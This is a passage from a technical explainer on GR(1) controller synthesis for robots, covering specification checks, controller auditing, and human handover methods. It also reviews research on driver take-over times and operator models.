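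One way to achieve the fourth is to accept only assumptions that the environment can satisfy whatever the robot does. A program can check this by swapping the roles and synthesising a strategy for the environment. Bloem and colleagues consider the condition rather strong. It would rule out the maze, where each robot can always block the other.

At the other extreme, a program could synthesise both robots' controllers together. The maze would then be easy, but the result would hold only for that partner. Assume-guarantee synthesis, by Krishnendu Chatterjee and Thomas Henzinger, is a compromise. It looks for two controllers that work together and keep working if either is replaced by another that meets the same specification.

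Such a pair doesn't always exist. Suppose one device must signal infinitely often but never at two steps in a row, and another must repeat each signal one step later and never be silent for two steps in a row. They can both succeed if the first device signals at every second step. But the first device's specification also allows it to signal at every third step, and then the second device can't meet both of its requirements.

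Majumdar and colleagues keep the other robot as an opponent but require that, at every point in the play, the environment still has some way to satisfy all its liveness assumptions. They call a controller that meets this condition non-conflicting. The condition rules out a robot that parks in the passage but allows one that waits its turn.

An additional LTL guarantee can't express this condition, because LTL describes what happens in a single trace and the condition is about what could have happened instead. A trace in which the other robot never moves is acceptable if that robot always had room to move. Majumdar and colleagues therefore change the algorithm. Their one-step operation takes two sets of states, P and P′, and finds the states from which the robot can force play into one of the two sets and from which at least one move leads into P. This adds a fourth nested loop to the usual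 three, but the worst-case running time still grows with the square of the number of states. On the maze, the new algorithm produced the controller that waits.

A non-conflicting controller meets its guarantees in any environment that satisfies the assumptions whenever it can. Some realizable specifications have no such controller, and the algorithm reports this.

Cooperative reactive synthesis first looks for a controller that enforces both the assumptions and the guarantees, and relaxes this demand if there is none. *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, by Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert, shows how to synthesise controllers that never prevent the environment from satisfying an assumption, even if the specification allows them to. It also provides fast heuristics for detecting such specifications.

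### From skills to a state machine

Conner and colleagues show how the same problem arises in specifications that software generates for real robots. Their pipeline produces controllers for FlexBE, a framework that runs state machines on ROS 2 robots and lets a person supervise them:

1. A configuration file describes each of the robot's skills, including the conditions for starting it and the effects of each result.
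2. Given a goal and a starting situation, the pipeline generates a GR(1) specification.
3. An optional test checks for well-separation.
4. Slugs computes a controller.
5. An auditor checks that controller for defects.
6. A reducer merges states that behave identically.
7. The pipeline translates the result into a FlexBE state machine.

One of the two design choices in the second step is how to encode the skills. One-hot encoding uses a separate proposition for each skill and each of its results. Enumerated encoding numbers the skills, writes each number in binary, and shares the inputs "completed" and "failure" among all of them. For a quadcopter with 51 skills, switching from one-hot to enumerated encoding reduced the inputs from 84 to 2 and the outputs from 91 to 46.

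The table compares the encodings on six problems from four domains. Times are for the realizability check, and sizes are the number of states after merging. Most figures are averages over 20 or 40 random orders of declaring the propositions, but those for deliveries with doors come from a single order.

| Problem | Time, one-hot | Time, enumerated | States, one-hot | States, enumerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
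| Coffee maker | 0.08 ms | 0.05 ms | 3.5 | 4 |
| Coffee maker with failures | 2.1 ms | 0.06 ms | 3 | 4 |
| Farmer, wolf, goat and corn crossing two rivers | 54 ms | 91 ms | 23 | 23 |
| Deliveries in a house | 449 s | 149 s | 19 | 19 |
| The same, with closed fridge and pantry | 25,842 s | 235 s | 27 | 27 |
| Quadcopter | 19.7 s | 9.3 s | 77 | 106 |

Enumerated encoding was faster on five of the six problems. The 110-fold difference in the fifth row is less reliable than it looks, because speed also depends heavily on declaration order. In a separate test of that problem with enumerated encoding, the slowest of 22 orders took 99 times as long as the fastest. The quadcopter's enumerated controller was larger than its one-hot controller, but in one comparison it produced a smaller FlexBE machine, with 54 states instead of 69.

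### Two ways to allow for failure

The other design choice is how to handle skills that can fail. A guarantee such as GF finished is usually unrealizable on its own, because the environment can report failure every time.

The first solution, which Conner and colleagues call System-Goal, weakens the guarantee to GF (finished ∨ an attempt has failed). If only finitely many attempts fail, the robot has to finish. If attempts keep failing forever, it doesn't have to finish, even if others succeed in between.

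The alternative, Fair-Outcome, keeps the guarantee and adds an assumption for each skill, such as GF (move ⇒ X moved). The assumption is meant to ensure that repeated attempts eventually succeed, but the implication is also true whenever the robot isn't trying to move. In the river and delivery problems, the robot must log each failure before trying again. The environment can therefore satisfy the assumption during the logging steps and make every move fail, so the specification is unrealizable.

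An obvious repair is to add a memory bit, "pending", which becomes true when the robot starts a move and stays true until a move succeeds. The assumption becomes GF (pending ⇒ X moved), and the logging steps no longer satisfy it. The specification is then realizable, but the robot can satisfy it by making the assumption false. If a move fails and the robot never tries again, "pending" stays true forever, and the environment can't report a successful move that the robot hasn't attempted. This violates the assumption, so the robot no longer has to finish.

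The table shows the results for the five problems in which skills can fail. "Trap" means that synthesis succeeded but the controller could enter a cycle from which it couldn't reach the goal.

| Problem | System-Goal | Fair-Outcome | Fair-Outcome with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee maker with failures | usable controller | usable controller | usable controller |
| Two rivers | usable controller | unrealizable | usable controller |
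| Deliveries | usable controller | unrealizable | trap |
| Deliveries with closed fridge and pantry | usable controller | unrealizable | trap |
| Quadcopter | usable controller | usable controller | trap |

Plain Fair-Outcome works for the coffee maker because the controller can retry immediately, without a logging step. It also works for the quadcopter because the goal there is "finished or failed", which an aborted mission satisfies.

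One delivery controller contained twelve traps. In one of them, a cycle of three states, the robot kept trying to put an item down and never tried to move again. All 44 controllers that slugs computed for the simpler delivery problem under Fair-Outcome with memory, across both encodings and all 22 declaration orders, had at least one trap. Checking the quadcopter's one-hot specification for realizability took 9.4 hours, and the auditor then rejected the controller.

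Conner and colleagues tried to fix the problem by adding a guarantee that the robot keeps retrying, GF (pending ⇒ active). The resulting controller had the same states and transitions, because the robot doesn't have to meet this guarantee either when an assumption is broken. They suggest a safety guarantee might work instead, with explicit rules for when the robot may give up.

They recommend System-Goal with enumerated encoding and no memory bit as a starting point for this software. System-Goal avoids the trap partly because it guarantees less. For example, a robot whose gripper always fails satisfies its specification without ever delivering anything.

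### What the auditor checks

The auditor examines the controller itself, as a graph of states and transitions, so it doesn't depend on the encoding or on how slugs works. It looks for three kinds of defect:

- **Protocol violations.** The controller must run only one skill at a time. Each skill it starts must return exactly one result at the next step, and no other skill may return one.
- **Deadlocks.** Every reachable state must have a next state.
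- **Traps.** The auditor groups states that can all reach one another. It marks every group that contains both a cycle and the goal, then every group from which a marked one is reachable. Any unmarked group with a cycle is a trap.

Conner and colleagues prove that a completed audit finds a defect of these kinds exactly when one exists. In the main experiments, each audit of a newly synthesised controller took at most about 75 milliseconds.

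A controller without traps may still never reach its goal. The auditor accepts a cycle in which a robot retries a failed grasp, because the next attempt might succeed and exit the cycle. But the environment can make every attempt fail. The auditor's pass also applies only to the controller it examined, and slugs can produce a different one from the same specification if the designer declares the propositions in another order.

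The well-separation test is still useful when an auditor is available, because every controller with a trap came from a specification that had failed the test. With the memory bit, the coffee and river specifications also failed the test, but their controllers passed the audit.

The auditor should run before the reducer, because merging states can hide a trap. Conner and colleagues prove that, for every permitted sequence of inputs, the reduced controller starts the same skills with the same settings as the original. They have no such proof for the translation into FlexBE, so they tested it by forcing skills to fail in simulation and checking that the state machine followed the right transition.

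They also flew the quadcopter more than a dozen times, using controllers with both encodings. They didn't systematically record the results for each encoding, so the flights show that the whole chain can work but not how reliable it is.

### Requirements that have no effect

A specification can pass all these checks and still contain a redundant, or vacuous, requirement. For example, if one rule bans a robot from ever entering the kitchen, a second rule that bans it from entering when someone is there has no effect. This may be harmless, but it may also mean that the first rule is too broad and should have applied only at night.

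A program can detect such a requirement by looking for a trace that violates it and satisfies all the others. If there is none, the requirement is vacuous. Maoz and Shalom (2020), in *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications*, reduce the problem to LTL satisfiability in a similar way, and compute a vacuity core to locate the cause. They found that vacuities were common in published specifications and that removing them sometimes made synthesis much faster. The program can't determine whether a vacuous requirement is a mistake, so the designer has to check.

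### A checklist

The table lists the checks in a practical order. "Proof" means a mathematical argument covers every case, provided the software implements the method correctly. "Test" means the check covers only the cases someone tried. Conner and colleagues' pipeline continues after a failed well-separation test but stops when an audit finds a defect. If an audit runs out of time, the pipeline continues and labels the result incomplete. A designer should normally treat an incomplete result as a failure.

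| Step | Check | What a pass establishes | Proof or test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look for a trace that satisfies all the assumptions. | The assumptions don't contradict one another. | Proof |
| 2 | Look for vacuous requirements. | Each requirement rules out something that the others allow. | Proof |
| 3 | Test for well-separation. | No controller can force an assumption to fail. | Proof |
| 4 | Synthesise the controller. | The guarantees hold whenever the assumptions do. | Proof |
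| 5 | Audit the controller. | It has no protocol violations, deadlocks or traps. | Proof, for this controller only |
| 6 | Show sample runs to the person who wants the task done. | The controller does what they meant in those runs. | Test |
| 7 | Merge equivalent states. | The smaller controller behaves like the original. | Proof; a second audit tests the software |
| 8 | Force each skill to fail in simulation. | The running software responds as the controller specifies in those cases. | Test |
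| 9 | Run the controller on the robot. | The robot carries out the task under the conditions of those runs. | Test |

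## Building a controller that hands over to a person in time

When no repair is acceptable, the remaining option is to hand over to a person. Driving is an example, since nobody would drop the rule against collisions and nobody can promise how other drivers will behave.

*Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems* (Li, Sadigh and colleagues, 2014) presents a method for building a controller that hands over to a person in time. The algorithm starts with an unrealizable GR(1) specification and a response time T, the number of steps of warning that the person needs. It finds a set of environment moves that lead towards failure, then synthesises a controller that works as long as none of them happens and a monitor that alerts the person when one does.

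### Who is driving?

The complete controller has three parts:

- The automatic controller reads the inputs and sets the outputs, like any other synthesised controller.
- The person can read the same inputs and set the same outputs. Li and colleagues draw the person as a finite-state machine but make no assumption about how it behaves.
- The advisory controller decides who should be in control. Its only output is a proposition called "auto", which is true while the automatic controller may drive and false when the person has to take over.

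A second proposition, "active", is true while the person is driving. The person can take over at any time, for instance by pressing a pedal, and their outputs then replace the automatic controller's. After an alert, "auto" may become false before "active" becomes true, because the person hasn't reacted yet. The automatic controller is still driving during that interval, so the alert has to come early enough for it to drive safely until the person takes over.

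### Four criteria

In 2013, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration defined five levels of automation for cars. At Level 3, the car does all the driving under certain conditions, but the driver must be available to take over occasionally, with "sufficiently comfortable transition time". Li and colleagues derive four criteria from this definition. They call a state failure-prone if it is a dead end, where the robot has no legal reply to the environment's next input, or part of a trap, where the environment can keep some goal out of reach forever.

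- Monitoring: the decision to alert the person depends only on what has happened so far, up to and including the environment's latest input. It can't depend on predictions.
- Minimally intervening: the alerts cost as little as possible. The cost combines the probability that the environment will go on to force a failure with the burden on the person of taking control.
- Prescient: the alert comes at least T steps before any failure-prone state.
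- Conditionally correct: while "auto" is true, the automatic controller is never in a failure-prone state. After an alert, it stays out of such states for another T − 1 steps.

With T = 1, the last requirement covers no steps, so the automatic controller does not have to guarantee the person anything once the alert has sounded.

### From a counterstrategy to an alert

The algorithm combines a counterstrategy with a standard problem about graphs:

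1. Check whether the specification is realizable. If it is, synthesise an ordinary controller, which needs no help from a person.
2. Otherwise, compute a counterstrategy and draw it as a graph. Each node gives the current value of every proposition and the contents of the counterstrategy's memory. Each edge stands for the environment's next input and one legal reply by the robot.
3. Mark the dead ends and the traps. The traps are the nodes on cycles.
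4. Contract each cycle into a single node, so that the graph has no cycles left. The dead ends and the contracted cycles are the failure-prone nodes.
5. Give every edge a weight.
6. Exclude every node that is fewer than T steps from a failure-prone node, including the failure-prone nodes themselves.
7. Find the cheapest set of edges whose removal cuts every path from the start to the excluded nodes. This is a minimum cut, and fast algorithms for it are well known.
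8. Turn each cut edge into an assumption of the form G (a ⇒ ¬X b). Here a describes the state that the edge leaves, and b describes the environment's next input.
9. Synthesise the automatic controller under the original and the new assumptions together. The advisory controller sets "auto" to false as soon as the environment violates a new assumption.

An edge that leads to a failure-prone node has weight 1. The weight of any other edge is

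penalty × distance / moves.

The distance is the length of the shortest path from the edge's starting node to a failure-prone node. "Moves" is the number of legal inputs the environment could choose at the starting node. The designer sets the penalty, which must be small enough to keep the weight below 1.

The distance increases the penalty for early alerts, because a person who takes over early has to drive for longer. Dividing by the number of moves lowers the penalty for an edge that the environment is less likely to take. If the environment picks its move at random from nine legal inputs, it picks each one a ninth of the time. Li and colleagues say that these inputs come from the counterstrategy, which would often leave only one. Li's dissertation, *Specification Mining* (2013), gives a fuller account of the method. It counts every input that violates no safety assumption, and this is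 the definition that fits the examples.

### A small graph

Suppose play starts at s, where the environment can move to a or b. Both lead to d, and d leads to a dead end, f. The environment has one move everywhere else, and the penalty is 0.4.

| Edge | Distance to f | Moves | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| s → a | 3 | 2 | 0.4 × 3 / 2 = 0.6 |
| s → b | 3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| a → d | 2 | 1 | 0.4 × 2 / 1 = 0.8 |
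| b → d | 2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| d → f | 1 | 1 | 1, because f is failure-prone |

There are five ways to separate s from f without cutting more edges than necessary:

| Edges cut | Total cost | Steps of warning |
|---|---|---|
| d → f | 1 | 1 |
| s → a and s → b | 1.2 | 3 |
| s → a and b → d | 1.4 | 2 or 3 |
| s → b and a → d | 1.4 | 2 or 3 |
| a → d and b → d | 1.6 | 2 |

For T = 1, the minimum-cost cut is d → f, and the alert comes as the environment makes its last move. For T = 2, the algorithm excludes d as well as f, so the alert must come before that move. The cut then moves back to the two edges leaving s, at a cost of 1.2. For T = 4, even s is too close to failure for any alert to come early enough.

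With T = 2, the person gets three steps of warning, although two would have been enough. The algorithm doesn't wait because it minimises the total weight of all the cut edges, even if a single run can use only one of them. This isn't quite the same as minimising how much the person has to do. Each run passes through either a or b, so an alert there has an expected weight of 0.8, less than the 1.2 for an alert at s. But the weights of both edges add up to 1.6, so the algorithm alerts the person at s.

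The penalty also affects when the alert comes. If the designer lowers it from 0.4 to 0.3, the two edges leaving s add up to 0.9, which is less than the 1 for d → f, so the alert comes at s even when T = 1. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) describes the choice of edges as a measure of how conservative the controller is. Cutting near the start is more conservative than cutting near the end because it keeps play well away from failure.

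These figures depend on how one reads step 6. Li and colleagues write that the algorithm removes the excluded nodes, then connects a sink to the nodes that have no outgoing edges left. Taken literally, this deletes f and the edge d → f even for T = 1, so the minimum-weight cut would be the one at s. But in their worked example, the cut consists of the edges into the failure-prone node. Giving such edges a weight would also be pointless if the algorithm always deleted them.

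Literally removing the excluded nodes can even leave a dangerous move uncut. Suppose a node has one edge into the excluded part of the graph and another edge elsewhere. After the removal it still has an outgoing edge, so nothing connects it to the sink. Merging the excluded nodes into the sink avoids both problems, and the costs above assume that the algorithm does this.

### The doorway again

The worked example uses the same three formulas as the unrealizable doorway task, including the assumption GF ¬x (the doorway is blocked infinitely often).

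The counterstrategy graph has three starting nodes, one for each legal state. Each has one edge, and all three edges lead to the same trap, in which the doorway is blocked forever. With T = 1, the algorithm cuts all three edges. Under the resulting assumptions, the environment cannot block the doorway at the next step, whichever legal state the robot is in.

These assumptions contradict the original one as long as the robot stays out of the doorway while it is blocked. If the doorway is blocked infinitely often, the alert will eventually come, and the automatic controller will drive only until then. The handover algorithm doesn't check for such contradictions, although the assumption-mining procedure in Li's dissertation does.

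An ordinary repair of the same three formulas could add a much weaker assumption, GF x, which Li also suggests. It lets the robot wait outside until the doorway is clear. But GF x is a liveness assumption, so a monitor can't detect a violation and alert the person. The handover method has to use assumptions that fail at a definite step, and these may rule out far more than necessary.

### Following another car

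Li and colleagues implemented the algorithm as an extension of RATSY, a GR(1) synthesis program, and describe one driving problem in detail. The road has two lanes, one made up of squares 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 and the other of squares 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The controlled car, A, starts in square 4 and has to keep car B in view. Car B is directly ahead in square 6, and car C is behind them in the other lane, in square 1.

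Cars A and C can move up to two squares forward at each step, and B can move one. Car A sees two squares ahead in both lanes, but a car directly in front blocks its view of everything beyond it. The cars must not collide, and two cars that are side by side must not swap lanes at the same step.

No controller can guarantee this, because C can get between A and B. At the first step, C moves up to square 5 and B moves on to 8. Suppose A follows to 6. At the next step, C cuts in at 8 while B moves to 10. The rule about swapping lanes keeps A out of square 7, and the other cars occupy 8 and 10, so A has to stay where it is, and C blocks its view of B. If A stays in square 4 at the first step instead, C can also block its view at the next step.

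For T = 1, the algorithm returns three conditions, all on the environment's move from the starting position. Under Li's version of the specification, C doesn't deliberately drive into A, so each of the other cars has three legal moves. The table shows which of the nine combinations alert the driver.

| | C stays in 1 | C moves to 3 | C moves to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B stays in 6 | – | alert | alert |
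| B moves to 7 | – | – | – |
| B moves to 8 | – | – | alert |

If the other drivers chose at random, the first step would produce an alert one time in three. As long as they avoid the three combinations, the automatic controller guarantees that A keeps B in view.

The example shows the method only with the shortest possible warning. The combination in the bottom right corner leads directly to a position where C can block A's view at the next step. With T = 2, the start would therefore be too close to failure, and the driver would have to be in control from the beginning. Li and colleagues report the conditions themselves, but no running times for this example and no tests with drivers.

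Li adds a second example, in which a car has to get through a stretch of road three squares long and two lanes wide. It can change lanes or move forward but can't back up. Another car on the same stretch can mirror its movements. If the controlled car enters at square 4 while the other is in front of it at square 5, the other car can block it by staying put until the controlled car changes lanes, then changing lanes too. The algorithm's conditions describe these blocking moves. Because nobody crashes, the failure is classed as a trap rather than a dead end.

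### What the theorem takes for granted

Li and colleagues prove that, under several assumptions, the algorithm returns either a fully automatic controller or a handover controller that meets all four criteria.

The counterstrategy has to be optimal, meaning it forces a failure as quickly as possible. Otherwise the distances in the graph are too long. If the graph shows a four-step route to failure but the environment also has a two-step one, a monitor designed for T = 4 might give the person only two steps of warning. An ordinary counterstrategy isn't necessarily the fastest. Könighofer's, for example, moves to an earlier layer whenever it can, but getting through a layer can take many steps.

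One counterstrategy may also not be enough. If the environment can still win another way after the cut, the algorithm has to run again on a new graph. Each round finds the minimum-weight cut in its own graph, but the cuts from several rounds may have a higher total weight than some other set of conditions.

The start has to be at least T steps from every failure-prone node. If it isn't, Li recommends that the person take control immediately. This condition can be hard to meet when the failure is a trap. For the corridor robot that can't get past r5, the counterstrategy has four states, and the robot can move back and forth among them. They contract into a single failure-prone node that includes the start, so the person would have to drive from the first step whatever the value of T. That seems excessive when the passer-by may walk away after a few seconds. The method doesn't allow for this,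 because it assumes that the environment will keep following the counterstrategy once it has reached a trap.

The random choice of inputs is less of a problem. It affects the weights, and so the choice among possible alerts, but not the amount of warning. Li and colleagues note that a designer could use any other probabilities instead. Without good probabilities, though, "minimally intervening" doesn't mean much. A driver stuck behind two slower cars, for example, probably doesn't choose among the available squares at random.

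The size of the counterstrategy graph is a more practical obstacle. The algorithm assigns weights to individual edges, so it has to list every node separately, and Kuvent and colleagues found that counterstrategies often have thousands of states. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and propose looking for symbolic algorithms, which work on whole sets of states at once.

Another problem is that the graph's nodes include the counterstrategy's memory, but the controller's states don't. Under the definition, a controller state is therefore failure-prone if its propositions match those of any failure-prone node. In the doorway example, the trap is "doorway blocked, robot outside", which is also one of the three starting states. By this definition, the automatic controller can start in a failure-prone state without an alert, which violates the fourth criterion. Keeping track of the memory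 would presumably solve the problem, but the algorithm's monitor uses only the current state and the next input.

The proof doesn't show that the controller will choose legal moves between the alert and the takeover. The synthesis program computes the automatic controller under the new assumptions, and an alert means that one of them has just failed. From then on, the specification no longer restricts what the controller does. The proof shows only that the robot still has legal moves, because there is no failure-prone state within the next T − 1 steps. A designer therefore has to add suitable replies for this interval. The counterstrategy graph could supply some of them, since it lists the robot's legal replies.

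### Giving control back

After an alert, the person also needs to know when they can stop driving. Li and colleagues suggest that the advisory controller could keep monitoring the environment and signal when the game reaches a state from which the automatic controller can meet the specification under the added assumptions. They leave the details to future work.

Li describes a more definite procedure:

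1. While extracting the automatic controller, the synthesis program records the set W of states from which that controller can win whatever the environment does for the next T steps.
2. While the person is driving, the advisory controller checks at each step whether the current state is in W.
3. When it is, the advisory controller tells the person that the automatic controller is ready.
4. The person may hand back control as long as the state remains in W.

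The dissertation doesn't explain how to compute W. One way would be to start with the states from which the controller wins under the added assumptions and apply the controllable predecessor T times, keeping only winning states each time. In this calculation, the environment would have to obey only the original assumptions.

W would then be stricter than the condition for continuing to drive. In the car example, the automatic controller may drive from the starting position, but it couldn't take back control there, because the other cars' next move might cause an alert. If the two conditions were the same, the person might hand over control and get it back one step later.

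Play is not guaranteed to return to W. If C stays between the other two cars, the driver may have to finish the journey. Li doesn't test the procedure in either example. Sadigh, writing four years later, gives only the shorter sketch and still describes the question as open.

### What came after

Sadigh's version of the method is otherwise almost the same as the original. Sadigh compares it with the minimal assumptions that Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann studied in 2008. Finding a minimal set of edges to remove from the whole game graph is NP-hard. Cutting edges in a counterstrategy is easier, and the resulting conditions are easier to check with real sensors. Sadigh names two limitations, the lack of a model of the operator and the need to list the whole graph. The dissertation also uses the diagnosis and repair method of Ghosh and colleagues to decide when to transfer control under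 an STL specification.

A model of the operator could also be wrong. Bloem and colleagues advise designers to be sceptical of their assumptions about human operators, as they should be about components that interact physically with the environment.

Other researchers have worked on the missing model of the person. Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues (2016) account for uncertain and imperfect operators in *Synthesis of Human-in-the-Loop Control Protocols for Autonomous Systems*. Their example is a remotely controlled drone that watches a road network and has some autonomy. They use PRISM and PRISM-games, which analyse probabilistic models, so they can represent the operator's behaviour as probabilities.

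Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, learn the model of the person instead. Their software uses simulations of a person's behaviour to build a small finite-state machine that approximates it. A synthesis program then checks whether any controller can guarantee safety when it shares control with that machine. If none can, the designer either refines the model of the person or changes which actions the automation controls. They have applied this method to a simplified driving scenario. The safety guarantee depends on the accuracy of the learned model, which is deliberately coarse.

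A robot can also ask for help without giving up control. *Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance* (Gitelson, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm that takes turns with a person to place or remove blocks on a grid of nine cells. The robot doesn't know the person's goal, and it has to keep returning to arrangements in which at least four cells are full and no two blocks are next to each other.

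Before play starts, the software computes a strategy template, a compact description of many strategies. The robot can therefore change its plan during play without solving the game again. If the person keeps filling a diagonal, the robot chooses an arrangement that contains the diagonal, so both can succeed. If the person keeps ruling out every suitable arrangement, the robot asks for a specific change, such as removing the block in the middle.

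This has the same purpose as the "minimally intervening" criterion, but the robot asks the person for one move instead of asking them to drive. It also handles traps that the 2014 method would treat as failures, because the requested move can break the cycle. The method works for any LTL task, and Gitelson and colleagues tested it on a real robot arm and with simulated people in a cooking game. The robot is certain to succeed only if the person eventually does what it asks.

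## What a handover assumes about the person, and other ways to share control

The handover method guarantees a person at least T steps of warning, but the designer has to choose T before synthesis starts. The guarantee is useful only if people can regain control in that time. Researchers have measured how long this takes, mainly in cars.

### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 520 average take-over times from 129 studies. Almost all the studies used driving simulators, and many had only about 20 participants. Take-over time was measured from when the car asked the driver to take over, or when a critical event occurred, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button.

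These 520 figures average 2.72 seconds and range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, according to Liang, Calvert and van Lint's (2026) review of 100 articles, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. Much of this range comes from differences between the tasks. People took 0.87 seconds on average to brake when a red stop sign appeared in one experiment, and 19.8 seconds in another that gave them a 60-second countdown.

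Zhang and colleagues found that drivers take over sooner when the situation is urgent, when they have already taken over in the same experiment, and when the request includes a sound or vibration. They take longer if they are holding a device or doing something else they have to look at. Age had no consistent effect.

The amount of warning matters too. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier review of 25 studies, which gives these averages for the four most common warning times:

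| Warning | Mean take-over time |
|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s |
| 4 s | 2.05 s |
| 6 s | 2.69 s |
| 7 s | 3.04 s |

Take-over time therefore depends partly on the warning, and hence on T itself, so a designer cannot measure it once and use the result as T.

Averages also hide the slowest drivers, who matter most for safety. Take-over times are right-skewed, meaning a minority of people take much longer than the rest. Martens and Zhang, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, warn in *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020) that individual times could be much longer than the means they analysed. The spread also grows with the mean. In the experiment with the 60-second countdown, the standard deviation was 9.3 seconds.

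Liang and colleagues note that take-over times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. They calculate a mean take-over time of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 take-overs reported by four car manufacturers. They conclude that no fixed warning time suits all drivers and situations, and propose that the car predict the driver's take-over time and add a buffer.

### Touching the wheel and understanding the road

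A driver can put their hands on the wheel without knowing what is happening on the road. The international standard ISO 21959 measures take-over time up to "the start of manual driving", which researchers interpret in two ways. Some measure until the driver touches the wheel or presses a button to switch to manual driving. Others, including Liang and colleagues, measure until the first deliberate input, which usually means turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way.

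The choice matters because getting hands and feet in place seems to be largely a reflex, and the time drivers take to do it changes little from one situation to another. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) reports that drivers who were more aware of the situation looked up and switched modes sooner, but that awareness added little to explaining their take-over times.

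Even the first deliberate input is only the start of a take-over. Li, Xuan and Li (2023), in *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior*, divide it into reaction, control and recovery. The later phases need to be measured separately, as a simulator study with 30 drivers, *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, shows. The gap to the car in front and that car's acceleration had no significant effect on how soon drivers reacted, but both affected how long they then took to bring their own car under control.

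The best warning time depends on what the designer wants to improve. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites one study in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds of warning but most safely with seven. In another, drivers understood the situation best with 16 to 30 seconds. A designer who bases T on how soon drivers touch a pedal will therefore make it too short.

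T can also be too large. Liang and colleagues find that take-overs go better when the warning gives the driver somewhat more time than they need, but worse when it gives much more. A driver may think a very early request is a false alarm and ignore it.

### From seconds to steps

To get T, a designer divides the time the driver needs by the step length and rounds up. If each step of the car-following controller from the last section lasts one second, an average take-over time of 2.72 seconds requires T = 3, but the controller's starting position already ruled out even T = 2. Three-second steps would bring T down to 1, but the model would then leave out most of what the other cars can do in that time.

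Suppose a different controller, also with one-second steps, can give longer warnings. In the study with 30 drivers, the mean reaction time was 3.12 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.62 seconds. The table shows how many take-overs would come too late, based on these two figures, if reaction times followed a normal distribution (a symmetric bell curve) or a lognormal distribution (skewed to the right).

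| Warning | Late take-overs, bell curve | Late take-overs, right-skewed curve |
|---|---|---|
| T = 4 | 7.8% | 8.7% |
| T = 5 | 0.12% | 0.63% |
| T = 6 | 0.0002% | 0.03% |

The choice of curve hardly matters at T = 4 but changes the answer more than a hundredfold at T = 6. Thirty drivers are far too few to show which curve is right for such rare events.

If the designer chooses T = 4 and a driver takes six seconds to take over, the automatic controller is guaranteed to avoid failure-prone states for only three steps after the alert. The driver could therefore take over when a collision is already unavoidable. T should also include the time the driver needs to steer to safety.

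Real cars can give much less warning than this. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes road tests in which two cars reached the limits of their lane-keeping systems. On average, one issued its takeover request 0.56 seconds before leaving its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Both warnings are shorter than one step of the controller above.

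### When nobody responds

No value of T is large enough for a driver who has fallen asleep. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, therefore requires a fallback. When the system reaches its limits, it issues a "transition demand" and keeps driving while it waits for the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't, the car carries out a minimum-risk manoeuvre, slowing to a stop. It must wait at least 10 seconds after the demand before starting the manoeuvre, except after a severe failure.

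Formally, the fallback replaces the original task with an easier one, F stopped ∧ G ¬crash, which the car has to complete without the driver. A designer could add this to the handover method by letting the automatic controller drive only in states from which it can still stop safely. If the driver responded late, the car would then fail its original task but still avoid a crash. This guarantee would need its own assumptions, for example that the driver behind brakes in time.

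In *Safe Handover in Mixed-Initiative Control for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues (2020) propose predicting critical situations further ahead. Their planner simulates the car's intended decisions in a simplified model of the road. If it finds a situation that the car can't handle reliably, it looks for an alternative that makes a handover unnecessary, or warns the driver earlier. They also designed a simulator study to test whether drivers benefit from an early request, an explanation or both, but the paper contains no results.

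### An operator who gets tired and makes mistakes

A fixed T describes when a person takes over, but not how well they do the job afterwards. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators* (Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, 2015) models human errors with a Markov decision process (MDP), in which each action leads to the possible next states with known probabilities. Synthesis then means finding the strategy with the best expected result, such as the shortest expected mission time.

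Their surveillance drone has to photograph waypoints along the roads. It flies itself, while the operator aims the camera and decides whether each picture is good enough. The model of the operator has four parts:

- Workload is low or high, with equal probability.
- The probability of a good picture depends on workload. In the standard setting, it is 0.9 when workload is low and 0.8 when it is high.
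- Fatigue sets in after a certain number of pictures, such as ten. The probabilities are then multiplied by a factor such as 0.7, which lowers them to 0.63 and 0.56.
- At three of the six waypoints, the operator chooses the next road, with fixed probabilities for each choice.

After a bad picture, the drone circles the waypoint and the operator tries again. Feng and colleagues combine this model with a model of the drone, which gives an MDP with about 60,000 states. They then use PRISM to find the best strategy.

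One result is a trade-off between speed and danger. The drone needs about 400 time units to visit three of the waypoints if it may cross restricted zones, and it then enters such a zone 0.75 times on average. It needs at least 1,040 time units if it must avoid the zones completely. These strategies are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other strategy improves one objective without making the other worse. In this example, the operator's choice of roads affected the trade-off most, and the operator's basic accuracy affected it more than tiredness did.

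Feng and colleagues had no data from real operators, so they invented the numbers to fit general trends in research on human performance. The example therefore shows how to calculate the effect of fatigue but doesn't measure its size.

Fixed probabilities are also a strong assumption about an operator who may change the plan for reasons the model leaves out. In a second version, the operator can choose any road, and the drone's strategy has to work even for the worst choices. But the worst possible operator could send the drone round a loop forever, so Feng and colleagues assume the operator leaves each choice to the drone with some minimum probability. As a compromise, they suggest that the designer specify a range of probabilities for each choice. A wider range makes the result more robust but usually worsens the guaranteed performance.

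### Asking for attention

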